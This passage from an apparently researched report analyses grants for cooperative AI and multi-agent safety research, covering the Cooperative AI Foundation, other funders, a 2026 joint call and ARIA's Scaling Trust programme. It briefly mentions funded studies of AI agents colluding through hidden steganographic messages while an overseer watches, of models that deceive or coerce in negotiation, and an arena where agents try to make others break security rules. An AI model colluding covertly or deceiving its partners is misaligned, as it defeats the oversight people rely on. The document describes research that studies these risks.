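| Procaccia, Harvard | Aligning an AI system with a group of people | USD 233,264 | 2024–2025 |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | How people judge whether agents help or hinder | USD 500,000 | 2024–2025 |
| Vinitsky, New York University | Adapting quickly to unfamiliar partners | USD 150,974 | 2024–2025 |
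| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | Measuring cooperation among competing agents | USD 347,424 | 2024–2026 |
| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | How cooperative norms emerge | USD 293,574 | 2024–2026 |
| Doshi-Velez, Harvard | AI support for humanitarian negotiators | USD 213,707 | 2024–2027 |
| Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | Spite and other goals that concern other agents | GBP 74,344 | 2025–2026 |
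| Hatz, Uppsala | Measuring AI systems' ability to coerce | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | Risks to peace from interacting agents | SEK 373,000 | 2025 |

The 17 grants total about USD 3.7 million, at 1.27 dollars to the pound, 1.09 dollars to the euro and 10 Swedish kronor to the dollar. The median grant is USD 187,000 and the mean is USD 217,000. The three largest grants account for 39% of the money. The total is a minimum because, as of July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had made four other grants that year that it had not yet published. According to CAIF's *Blog* index, the main list was last updated in April 2026.

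The typical grant length is harder to work out because CAIF gives only calendar years. A grant marked 2024–2025 could last anywhere from a few weeks to two years. Twelve of the 17 grants span two or three calendar years, which suggests that most last between one and two years.

Universities received 15 of the grants and 96% of the money, and the two institutes received about USD 132,000 between them. The focus on universities was partly deliberate, as the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) concentrated on academia in 2023 to build the foundations of the field. Although CAIF is a British charity, all its dollar grants went to American universities, which together received 84% of the total.

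Only the FOCAL and FLAIR grants helped to set up something that might outlast the funding. Both date from 2021, and together they make up 19% of the total. None of the 15 later grants set up a laboratory or gave an institute core funding. CAIF thus began by funding institutional homes and then turned to projects, although both early recipients had university backing and didn't have to build an organisation from nothing.

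Two of the grants, together about 12% of the money, fund work that belongs to cooperative AI but not to multi-agent safety. Procaccia's project is about how a single AI system can serve several people with different preferences, by letting them in effect vote on its actions or by maximising the product of their utilities. Doshi-Velez's project would help human negotiators in humanitarian crises form coalitions and find the relevant facts in long case files. Adding the Stanford project, a borderline case that relies on people's judgments of simulated agents, raises the share to 26%.

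CAIF's trustees make the final decision on any grant above £50,000 (£200,000 until 2024), which includes almost all of those in the table. A committee with some outside members advises them. The field is small enough that some people both advise CAIF and receive its grants. CAIF lists Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques among its seven advisors, and all three have received grants from it. One of the trustees, Jesse Clifton, is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. CAIF, its donor and some of its best-known recipients therefore probably hear much the same advice about what the field needs. These overlaps don't show that anyone had a say in their own grant, and CAIF has a policy on conflicts of interest, according to the Charity Commission.

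### Why the accounts and the list differ

CAIF's reported spending on grants fell by 43% in 2024, largely because of an accounting rule. CAIF records the full amount of a grant in the year it makes the offer, even if the recipient will spend the money over several years. If a grant is conditional, CAIF records it when the recipient meets the conditions.

Stanford's grant shows the effect, since the project is listed for 2024–2025 but the full USD 500,000 appears in the 2023 accounts, as £392,695. Harvard's 2023 entry of £293,158 matches the combined value of the Parkes and Procaccia grants, and neither project is listed as starting before 2024. These three grants make up 38% of CAIF's grant spending in 2023. If CAIF had made the offers a few weeks later, the accounts would have shown grants rising in 2024.

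Spreading each published grant evenly over its listed years gives a better picture of the research. By this method, support was about USD 170,000 in both 2021 and 2022, USD 500,000 in 2023, USD 1.3 million in 2024 and USD 1.2 million in 2025. The 2025 figure leaves out the four unpublished grants, so support may well have kept growing. These are rough estimates, since few projects spend their money evenly. The sums are also small for a whole field. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk alone spent more than twice the estimated total for all recipients of CAIF's published grants.

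The £1,028,238 that CAIF recorded as grant spending in 2024 also covers more than research projects.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowships | £278,142 | 27% |
| University of Michigan | £276,001 | 27% |
| University of Washington | £233,416 | 23% |
| Harvard University | £169,401 | 16% |
| MATS Research | £54,544 | 5% |
| Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems | £14,533 | 1% |
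| MLChallenges and conference attendance | £2,201 | under 1% |

The three university grants add up to £678,818, or two thirds of the total. Elsewhere, CAIF values the three research grants it awarded in 2024 at £657,000, and different exchange rates could easily explain the gap.

Most of the remaining third paid for training. CAIF announced its first PhD fellows only in January 2025, so it charged their £278,142 before they had officially started. Divided among the eight fully funded fellows, that is about £35,000 each. MATS and PIBBSS run programmes for early-career researchers. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes the work of two MATS scholars. One developed a way to measure how much power a language model agent has in a given environment. The other studied how accurately language models judge their own knowledge and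 predict what others know.

The earliest grants may not have passed through the charity. The grant to FLAIR, at Oxford, dates from 2021, but CAIF spent only £12,750 on grants between July and December 2022, and its accounts for 2023 and 2024 don't list Oxford as a recipient. Either CAIF paid the laboratory before July 2022, or somebody else did, most likely the donor. The 2023 accounts do list £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon. CAIF has published only one grant to that university, so this was probably most of FOCAL's USD 500,000, recorded two years after the grant's listed start.

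Other entries are harder to match between the published list and the accounts. Cornell's £194,277 in the 2023 accounts is, after currency conversion, almost exactly twice the published USD 123,682, so either the list gives only half of the award or one of the documents contains an error. New York University's project is listed from 2024 but is missing from that year's accounts, perhaps because CAIF attached conditions or made the offer in 2025.

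The accounts and the list both happen to total about £2.9 million, but they don't cover all the same grants. Only the accounts include fellowships, and only the list includes FLAIR and the 2025 grants. Many other grants appear in both, so adding the totals would count them twice.

### What three of the grants paid for

Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received USD 450,000, split equally between their universities, to study how language models cooperate and negotiate. They planned to study both what the models can do and what they tend to do. For example, a model might be able to strike a fair bargain but mislead the other side whenever that would get it a better deal.

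The main planned product was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The tasks would involve conversations with people and would test negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to work out what other agents believe and want. The results could help developers defend against models that deceive or coerce, and help researchers design models that reach agreement more often.

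These abilities are hard to separate. A negotiator who understands what the other side wants can propose a deal that suits both, or find the threat that will hurt most. CAIF's policy is to favour "differential progress", meaning research that improves cooperative abilities more than abilities that are also useful for harm. A benchmark for deception is hard to classify under this policy, because developers could use it to find deceptive models before release or to train models to deceive more convincingly.

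Michael Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty of the University of Michigan received USD 347,424 to develop standard ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is. They focus on mixed-motive settings, some of which may include people. The work covers agents built on language models and agents that learn by trial and error alongside other learners.

Their measures are based on outcomes, and the restaurant example shows why that matters. Suppose assistant A always books a single table. If B books everywhere, A's user gets −0.5 and B's user gets 1.5, for a total of 1. If A instead offers to book one table on condition that B does the same, and B agrees, each user gets 1, for a total of 2. A test of how much A cares about other people might give the higher score to the assistant that always holds back, while a test based on outcomes would give it to the one that makes the offer, because the total is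 higher. The Michigan project aims to reward agents for being creative and competent at promoting others' welfare, as well as for valuing it.

This kind of measurement is difficult because outcomes also depend on the partner. A clumsy assistant with a generous partner may do better than a skilful one whose partner never keeps its word. A fair test therefore has to pair each agent with many others, and the agent's score will depend on which partners the researchers choose. Much of the work of setting a standard would be agreeing on those partners.

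Max Kleiman-Weiner, at the University of Washington, received USD 293,574 to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents. A norm here is a rule that most members of a group follow and expect others to follow. The project involves building test environments such as GovSim, in which language models share a limited resource.

One agent taking slightly too much can destroy such a resource. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month from the full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can continue indefinitely. If one agent starts taking 12 tonnes and the others don't react, the lake refills to only 96 tonnes after the first month, then to 88, 72 and 40. In the fifth month the agents empty it, leaving no fish for anyone, including the agent that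 took more.

A norm could save the lake if the other agents noticed the breach and responded. Kleiman-Weiner's project is about which norms arise, when and how, and whether they form more easily or last longer if the agents can talk to each other. A designer who controlled all five agents could program a quota into them, but if the agents come from different companies, any rule they share has to come from somewhere else.

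All three projects produce ways of testing agents, as do the contest at MIT and Hatz's work on coercion at Uppsala. Together these five grants account for about a third of the published grant money. Such tests are most useful when other researchers adopt them, which usually happens, if at all, some time after the first results. Tilli (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many CAIF-funded projects were still unfinished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term effects. The Michigan grant and Kleiman-Weiner's both run into 2026.

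## Other funders, and whether the Foundation was the main one

Between 2023 and 2025, CAIF was probably the largest source of project grants specifically for research on interacting AI systems. It is much less clear that CAIF supplied most of the field's money, because funders with larger budgets may have paid for similar work and many researchers in the field had salaries that didn't depend on grants.

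### What to count

A narrow count includes only grants for research on harms from interacting AI systems, or on making such systems cooperate. A wider count includes grants for any research on multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn at once and affect each other's results. The widest count includes grants for AI safety in general.

SAGEflex, a University of Oxford electricity project, is a borderline case for the narrow count. It studies devices that learn to make their own decisions while working together to balance the power supply (University of Oxford, 2025). Grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn's team will write safety specifications, design a series of test problems and build a software platform. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds the project. A blackout caused by devices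 that each behaved sensibly would be a clear multi-agent failure. But if one company controlled all the devices, there might be no conflict of interest between their principals.

CAIF and its partners used a stricter definition in the joint call they launched in 2026. In the call's research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences asks for work on agents that different people or companies deploy, while acknowledging that most current systems are teams of agents under a single actor. This definition would exclude some of CAIF's own earlier grants, such as Procaccia's project on a single AI system that serves several people. The estimates below include all of CAIF's grants but leave out SAGEflex, because it is mainly about the power supply.

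CAIF committed about USD 3.8 million between 2023 and 2025. This figure combines the grants and fellowships in its accounts for 2023 and 2024 with the three grants it has published from 2025. It is a slight underestimate because it leaves out four unpublished grants from 2025.

This sum is small compared with the widest set of funders. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million (USD 34 million), according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The AI Safety Fund has more than USD 10 million. Counting only these two funds alongside CAIF, its share would be about 8%.

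Some of the general funding probably reached multi-agent work. The Alignment Project supports research in economics and game theory, among other fields. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the institute also made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and social systems from AI-related disruption. Financial markets are one of its examples, and a market full of AI traders is a multi-agent system. But neither programme was specifically for multi-agent research, so counting all their money would understate CAIF's importance.

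### Grants from other sources

The Foresight Institute awards USD 4.5–5.5 million a year, almost certainly not all of it for multi-agent research. The full amount would exceed CAIF's grants, but Foresight lists only eight recipients for the subject. Even at USD 300,000 each, near the top of its typical range, they would have received USD 2.4 million in total. Foresight does not give the amounts or dates of their grants.

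Only one of the eight, Toby Pilditch of Oxford, is listed with a university affiliation. The others include an independent researcher, an employee of the software company Salesforce and Chandler Smith, who works at CAIF. CAIF funded mostly universities, so Foresight seems to have supported a largely different group. Foresight may have been the easier funder for some of them to approach.

Their projects vary in how closely they fit the field. An earlier page from the Foresight Institute describes one that is plainly multi-agent safety, a test of whether AI agents can collude through steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking text) while an overseer is watching. Another grant supports a web application for workshops in which officials, academics and others act out possible futures of AI. A third funds research on embedded agents, whose own machinery is part of the world they act on,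 but researchers can study this topic with a single agent. The list also omits the Center on Long-Term Risk, although Foresight helped fund its work on spite.

The AI Safety Fund was a smaller source of grants for the field, but its individual grants may have been larger. Its 11 recipients shared more than USD 5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that now runs it. One of its two multi-agent projects, at the University of Toronto, is about how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents. If both projects received the average of about USD 455,000, they received about USD 0.9 million in total, and each grant was larger than all but two of CAIF's published ones.

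The fund chose from more than 100 proposals and was backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it would close. The Forum took over and plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent problems. Researchers who relied on this fund would therefore also have had reason to worry about whether their funding would continue.

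Other donors also gave large sums to FOCAL, Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, contributed USD 1 million, according to Kindora's *Founders Pledge Inc*, an entry on a website about charitable foundations. With the USD 3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research and CAIF's USD 500,000, that makes USD 4.5 million, more than all 17 of CAIF's published grants combined. The true total may be lower, because donors sometimes give through intermediaries and the Founders Pledge money could be part of the Center's gift.

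### CAIF's share

Any funder's share is hard to estimate because funders rarely publish grants by research subject. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a list of active research agendas, was partly meant to help funders see what others had funded and how much they had spent, "but this proves to be hard". The table gives four estimates for 2023–2025, and each row after the first adds to the one above or changes one of its assumptions.

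| What the total includes | Total | CAIF's share |
|---|---|---|
| CAIF, two average grants from the AI Safety Fund, and Foresight's eight recipients at USD 10,000 each | USD 4.8m | 79% |
| The same, but with Foresight's recipients at USD 300,000 each | USD 7.1m | 53% |
| Also the two other gifts to FOCAL | USD 11.1m | 34% |
| Also staff costs at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2023 and 2024 | USD 13.4m | 28% |

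The first two rows cover project grants and fellowships, apart from CAIF's seed grant to FOCAL. CAIF's grants to Procaccia and Doshi-Velez belong to cooperative AI but not to multi-agent safety. Removing them would lower CAIF's share by only two or three percentage points.

The gifts to FOCAL make a much larger difference. The Center on Emerging Risk Research announced its gift in 2021, and the year of the Founders Pledge gift is uncertain, so a strict count for 2023–2025 might exclude both. But CAIF's total probably includes most of its own grant to FOCAL, which is just as old. Counting that grant but not the larger gifts to the same laboratory would overstate CAIF's share of the funding.

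The last row uses the institute's staff costs because office costs distort its total spending. The figure is too high in that some of the staff did other work, and too low in that it omits everything the institute spent in 2025.

All four totals leave out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences' own programmes and public research councils. These funders may still have paid for relevant work between 2023 and 2025. They would have needed to spend only USD 0.5 million on the subject over those three years to bring CAIF's share below half under the second row's assumptions, or USD 2.8 million under the first row's, which are the most favourable to CAIF.

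The Oxford Witt Lab has a five-year public fellowship worth about USD 2.9 million. If the whole sum were counted in these three years, that award alone would bring CAIF's share just below half, even on the first row's assumptions. Jakob Foerster's 2023 grant from the European Research Council might lower the share further, although much of his work is on multi-agent learning in general.

Salaries at technology companies are another large omission. Employing five researchers at USD 250,000 a year each would have cost almost as much as CAIF committed over the period, and Google DeepMind may well have had more than five people working on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says the company spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, so multi-agent safety was evidently not its main concern.

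The premise that support came mainly as grants from CAIF is therefore plausible only for project grants, and counting the missing funders could overturn it even there. It is probably false for support overall. The case is stronger for CAIF's donor, Macroscopic Ventures, which also funded the USD 3 million gift to FOCAL. Under the third row's assumptions, Macroscopic Ventures ultimately supplied about 61% of the money, compared with CAIF's 34%.

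### The joint call of 2026

CAIF's position changed in June 2026, when it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA in a call worth up to USD 10 million, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. CAIF's own grants and fellowships came to about USD 2.3 million in 2023 and USD 1.3 million in 2024. Even if the partners spread the full USD 10 million over two years, they would provide more than twice as much per year as CAIF did in 2023.

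Awards last one to two years and provide up to USD 300,000 for exploratory work or pilot studies, or up to USD 1 million for more ambitious projects. The full sum would pay for ten projects at USD 1 million each or 33 at USD 300,000. The call does not list each partner's contribution, so CAIF's share is unclear.

Schmidt Sciences' research agenda lists the lack of realistic test environments as the first major bottleneck. Much existing work uses simplified games or simulated societies. The funders want tests in which many agents built on the most advanced models interact for long periods, with realistic tools, memories and budgets. Large tests of this kind are expensive, and one suggestion is to use smaller models trained to imitate the advanced ones. Researchers would then have to show that the imitations behave enough like the originals for the results to apply to the advanced models.

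The agenda also covers the science of agent networks, for example whether a group can develop goals or abilities that none of its members has. In a third area, researchers would test the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make binding promises. The funders prefer strengthening existing protocols to creating new ones, which would struggle to displace those that companies have adopted. The last area is oversight, which includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agent that started it, and limiting how fast agents can act when a network becomes unstable.

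This is considerably broader than most of CAIF's earlier grants, but it is not a general subsidy for research on agents. Reviewers ask whether there is a reason, such as a market failure, why companies would be unlikely to solve the problem themselves. That test matters because one of the funders is a large AI company, and better coordination between agents is also a commercial product.

The money still comes with short time limits. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences pays large multi-year awards as a series of one-year gifts, and the later gifts are "not assured" and depend partly on progress. A team with USD 1 million for two years could therefore not receive the second instalment, and it cannot count on extra time to finish. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years at once if a university needs the full sum before it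 hires a postdoc. In its answers to applicants, it also mentions flexible funding over about three years, although the call limits projects to two.

Within those limits, an award can cover the entire cost of a project. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists doctoral students, postdocs, software engineers, computing and conferences among the things an award can pay for. When Schmidt Sciences provides the money, a 10% cap on indirect costs applies. Companies cannot lead a project, and independent researchers must find an eligible nonprofit to manage the award, but a new charity could apply.

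The partners planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. No list of successful projects seems to have appeared by early December, so it is too early to say whether new organisations won any of the money.

### Teams and centres in ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA is also running its own, much larger programme, Scaling Trust. Its budget of £49.8 million (about USD 63 million) is more than four times the USD 15 million that CAIF's donor originally pledged. The programme had little effect on the field before 2026. ARIA published the idea behind it in 2025 and paid for short exploratory projects from December 2025 to February 2026, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. The first full call for proposals followed that month.

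The programme aims to let AI agents deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) divides the task into four steps, illustrated here with the restaurant example. An assistant first turns its user's vague wishes into precise rules, such as "find a table for tonight and don't reveal my other plans". It then negotiates with the other assistant, and they agree to book one table each. Next, the assistants need a procedure that enforces the agreement, perhaps by letting either booking go through only if both are for a single table. Finally, each user gets a short report with evidence that the procedure worked as agreed.

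ARIA also plans an "Arena" in which agents from different teams will compete for prizes from an initial pool of £8 million. Each agent will get one score for completing its task and another for obeying its security rules. With only the security score, an agent could do well by refusing to talk to anyone, even if that meant failing at a task such as booking a restaurant table. Some entrants will only attack, trying to make other agents break their rules. ARIA had planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027.

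Much of this work is practical cooperative AI, since it gives agents ways to make promises that others can rely on. It is also relevant to multi-agent safety, particularly attacks that pass between agents. But secure agreements can also serve bad purposes. Two pricing algorithms could use the same tools to enforce a cartel, and a programme on secure coordination would not by itself prevent that. Some of the work, such as that on data from automated manufacturing, is less relevant to either field.

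According to its *Applicant guidance*, ARIA funds research teams, which it calls Creators and which can be anything from one person to a large organisation. Exploratory research projects under Scaling Trust get about £100,000–300,000, and awards for software tools range from £200,000 to £2 million. ARIA also wants to fund three Research Centres, at about £2–3 million each, to attract talent and become "long-term nodes of expertise". A centre could be a new institute, foundation or company, a new centre at a university, or a unit within a larger body.

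The offer of Research Centres is close to what people who want institutional homes have asked for, but the fundamental research awards, which include the centres, last only 6 to 18 months, with possible renewal. A centre that received £3 million over 18 months would have £2 million a year, more than CAIF spent in total in 2024, but its founders would have to hire people before they knew whether the money would continue. ARIA plans to put more money into the most promising research in mid-2027, based on about a year's results.

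The centres would also work on fairly specific subjects: mathematical definitions of AI security, methods for proving that physical events happened as claimed, and security procedures that agents can design for themselves. None of these is the general study of conflict, miscoordination and collusion. A centre for AI security could become a home for part of the field, but a researcher studying how AI systems bargain under threat might not fit there.

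So far ARIA appears to have funded mainly teams. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven awards for tools and mentions two teams in fundamental research. University researchers lead or jointly lead three of the seven, two at Cambridge and one at Edinburgh. The Institute for Decentralized AI leads another, on the automated design of rules for interaction. This is the institute's second known grant for work on interacting agents. One Cambridge project, run jointly with the SINE Foundation, is called the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, but it does not seem to be one of the three Research Centres because ARIA lists it among the tools.

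The rolling call that followed ARIA's first round still offers money for all three centres, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page, so ARIA apparently funded none of them in that round. It reviews new applications every quarter but reserves the right to make no awards, so the centres could remain unfunded for some time.

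## Whether money, proposals or people limited growth

In 2024 CAIF received a little over 350 applications for research grants, funded three of them and left more than half of its grant budget unspent, so it could have paid for more research that year. Whether institutional homes would have helped depends on why it didn't fund more. New organisations might have written better proposals or trained more researchers, but they could have done little if the problem was a confusing call for applications.

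### What each shortage would look like

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can spend well, given its people, ideas and organisations. A shortage of money, fundable proposals or trained people could have kept multi-agent safety small.

If money limited growth, funders would have turned down good proposals because their budgets had run out, and larger budgets would soon have produced more research.

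If a shortage of fundable proposals limited growth, funders would have left money unspent even with plenty of applicants. A fundable proposal must be good and within the funder's scope, so competent researchers can fail to write one only because they misunderstood what the funder wants. In that case, clearer instructions should lead to more grants within months.

A shortage of trained people would also leave money unspent, but clearer instructions would help much less, because a doctorate takes years. Another sign of this shortage would be the same few senior people appearing as applicants, reviewers and supervisors.

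A field can also be short of money at one career stage and of people at another. It may have more able students than fellowships but too few senior researchers to take up the larger grants.

### Three grants from 350 applications

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) set four application deadlines between January and October 2024. The three successful proposals, worth £657,000 in total, seem to have been the Michigan project, Kleiman-Weiner's and Doshi-Velez's. Two more, worth about £170,000 together, were still awaiting revision in December, according to CAIF's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. Fewer than 1 in 100 applications had succeeded, a rate that would rise to about 1 in 70 if both revised proposals were successful.

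A large majority of the applications were out of scope, and many of the rest did not match CAIF's priorities. CAIF accepted three, none as first submitted. One applicant had already revised its proposal, and the other two had to meet conditions. CAIF encouraged several applicants with promising ideas to reapply, but none had by the end of the year.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) said it spent less than half of its 2024 budget on these grants, but did not say how large the budget was. The best guide is its earlier plan to commit up to £1.57 million. The £657,000 it spent on the grants is 42% of that. The three grants averaged £219,000, so three or four more of that size would have used up the rest, depending on how much of the plan was meant for fellowships. CAIF would therefore have needed only six or seven fundable proposals out of 350 to spend the full amount.

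A funder's spending on grants is the smaller of its budget and N × s × q × c, where N is the number of applications, s is the share in scope, q is the share of those that meet its standards, and c is the average grant. CAIF has not published s, but if it was 20%, then 70 applications were in scope and the three successes make q about 4%. If a clearer call had doubled the number in scope without lowering their quality, CAIF would have made six grants. Doubling q through better feedback would have had the same effect. Doubling both would have produced 12 grants costing £2.6 million, more than CAIF's income in 2024, so money would have become the limit.

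Other funders accepted a larger share of their applicants. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before choosing 60. UK AISI also received over 300 applications for its 20 grants to protect infrastructure and social systems. Climate Change AI (2026), a nonprofit that built another young field, funded 12 projects from over 400 submissions. The percentages below use these rounded figures.

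| Programme | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIF research grants, 2024 | just over 350 | 3 | 0.9% |
| Climate Change AI, 2026 | over 400 | 12 | 3% |
| AI Security Institute, infrastructure and social systems | over 300 | 20 | 7% |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | 7% |

At Climate Change AI's rate, CAIF would have made about ten grants. The comparison isn't quite fair to CAIF, because the Alignment Project accepts work in fields from mathematics to cognitive science, so more of its applicants were probably in scope. But the other funders may have had to reject good projects for lack of money, whereas CAIF had money left. If so, the difference in the share of applications good enough to fund was even larger than the table shows.

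### CAIF's diagnosis and its changes for 2025

CAIF mostly blamed itself, concluding that it had failed to explain what cooperative AI was and which work it most wanted. It had deliberately described its scope as broadly as possible.

Under the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 guidelines, a good researcher could be rejected for proposing work outside its priorities. The foundation believes that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, so it gives low priority to teams of agents that share a goal. It generally does not consider work on aligning one agent with one person, and it prefers research with large-scale benefits to narrow applications such as coordinating self-driving cars. A robotics group with an excellent plan for a fleet of delivery vehicles would have had little chance, even though it works on multi-agent systems by any ordinary definition.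 The high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the applicants lacked ability.

A second problem was the way CAIF made decisions. Its technical staff sorted the applications, then a committee of outside researchers recommended which ones to fund. The committee members had other jobs and changed from round to round, so nobody learned much from earlier decisions or was clearly responsible for them. This lack of continuity may have made it harder to help promising applicants improve. From the third round, the committee also checked which proposals the staff had sent for outside review. Each of the two committee stages added about a week, which can hardly explain why only three proposals succeeded.

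Staff time was also scarce. At three hours each, including feedback, 350 applications would take one person more than six months of full-time work. Most of CAIF's six employees had other duties, and it had to hire contractors as extra reviewers. It gave detailed feedback to many rejected applicants. Many of them took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance, while some applicants with promising proposals did not reapply.

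For 2025, CAIF listed specific research areas and asked applicants to choose at least one. It gave the highest priority to measuring the capabilities and tendencies of AI systems that affect cooperation. Applicants first sent a proposal of at most two pages, and CAIF invited only the best to submit a full one. Those invited received comments and could revise their plans before the final decision. CAIF's own staff took over making the recommendations, with outside researchers as advisers.

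The early-career track, which offered grants of up to £100,000 for up to a year, was also new. Its reviewers considered how much a grant would help a promising researcher's career as well as the merits of the project. This small change in the standard was reasonable if the field was short of people, but the grants did not provide lasting posts.

The new process accepted a higher risk of rejecting good proposals at the first stage, even though CAIF could not find enough of them. CAIF expected to save about 40% of the effort it spent on the early stages while losing very few good ideas, which would leave more time for the strongest applicants. This was a good trade if most weak proposals were easy to spot, but not if some of the best ideas came from newcomers who needed more than two pages to show how their work fitted the field.

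### Whether the 2025 round funded more

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) probably made more grants in 2025 than in 2024, but it may not have awarded more money. Two of the five grants it published in July 2025 belong at least partly to the previous round. Harvard's project matches an entry in the 2024 accounts, and New York University's, listed from 2024, was probably one of the two awaiting revision. That leaves seven grants for 2025, three published and four that were still unpublished, compared with the four or five that eventually came out of the 2024 round.

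Even that comparison may make the new process look better than it was, because one of the seven could be the second project left over from 2024. Sophia Hatz's grant at Uppsala is worth about £50,000, roughly the amount left after subtracting New York University's grant from the £170,000. But it was the first award on the early-career track, which did not exist in 2024, so the match may be a coincidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's study, which aims to raise awareness among diplomats, may have come to CAIF by another route.

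The three published grants from 2025 total about £154,000. The other four would have to average £126,000 for the total to match the 2024 round's £657,000. That is quite possible, since the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has reported a median grant of close to £150,000. If the other four were as small as the published ones, CAIF spent little more than half as much as in 2024.

The number of applicants in 2025 is also unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether a larger share succeeded. CAIF had planned two rounds a year, but it stopped accepting applications after the first deadline. The next call on its blog is the joint one of June 2026. Researchers had four chances to apply in 2024 and perhaps only one in 2025, which may have limited the number of grants even if the new process was good.

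CAIF also interpreted "early-career" broadly when it gave an award to Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research. It expected most applicants on this track to be within two or three years of a doctorate. Bringing in established researchers from neighbouring subjects may expand a small field faster than waiting for students to graduate.

### Signs of growth

The best available figures on interest in the field come from CAIF's programmes. A dash means there was no such programme or no figure is available. Fellowship figures are listed by the year people applied.

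| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest submissions | 672 | 878 | – | – |
| Contest entrants | 117 teams | 197 participants | – | – |
| People at the summer school | about 50 | 46 | over 65 | 45 |
| PhD fellowship applications | – | 150 or 177 | 240 | – |
| PhD fellows chosen | – | 16 | 14 | – |

Contest submissions rose by 31% from 2023 to 2024, but the number of people may not have risen. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted teams in 2023 and individual participants in 2024. If the 2023 teams had two members on average, 234 people took part that year, more than in 2024. Submissions may also have risen because the second contest was easier to enter. Training agents for Melting Pot in 2023 took a lot of computing power, while in 2024 entrants built agents from existing language models.

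Only 15 of the 2024 entries beat the best agent the organisers supplied for comparison, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. As with the grants, many people were interested and few produced strong work. But contests attract casual attempts, so this is weak evidence of how many capable researchers the field had.

Summer school attendance mainly reflects how many places CAIF offers. It rose to over 65 in 2025, according to CAIF's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, and fell to 45 in 2026, according to its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*. The fall need not mean that fewer people wanted to come. Tilli reports that 74% of those who attended in 2024 felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field. However, they had just spent four days with people who shared their interests, and their motivation may fade within a year.

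The fellowship figures are better evidence of demand, although CAIF has published two different numbers for the first year. The accounts and the impact report give 150 applications, while CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177. The number rose to 240 the following year, which *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes as a 35% increase. The rise is 60% from 150 but 36% from 177, so CAIF evidently used the higher figure. The lower figure may exclude incomplete applications or be an early estimate, so the smaller increase is safer to quote.

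CAIF judged 30% of the first year's applications, or 45 to 53 people, to be relevant and of high quality. It chose 16, and only eight of them received full funding. At the student level, CAIF had more good applicants than places, the opposite of what happened with its research grants. Some of the 45 to 53 would have looked weaker on closer inspection, but the field does not seem to have lacked able students who wanted to enter it.

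The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could probably have fully funded more fellows. Its grant spending in 2024 fell about £540,000 short of the maximum it had planned, and a fully funded fellow cost about £35,000. The unspent money would have paid for about 15 more, including the eight who became fellows without full funding. CAIF may have decided that those eight already had enough money. It seems to have become more selective in the second year. CAIF describes the fully funded fellows as being in the top 1% of applicants, which would literally be only two or three people. They can receive up to USD 40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years.

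How much money the field could absorb therefore depended on what the money was for. CAIF could not find enough research projects to use up its budget, but it could have spent more on students. More fellowships would not necessarily have produced more researchers, because most fellows already had a place at a university and would have finished their doctorates anyway. The fellowship may mainly affect which subject they choose.

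Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers or authors in multi-agent safety for this period. Such a count would be hard to make because a search for "multi-agent" would find many papers on using teams of language models to write software faster, which have little to do with safety, and would miss studies of threats or bargaining that do not use the term.

CAIF also advertised its programmes better as it hired more staff, so applications could have risen because more people had heard of CAIF, even if no more people were working on the subject. Interest in the field probably did grow between 2023 and 2025, but it is unclear by how much.

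### Whether organisations or people came first

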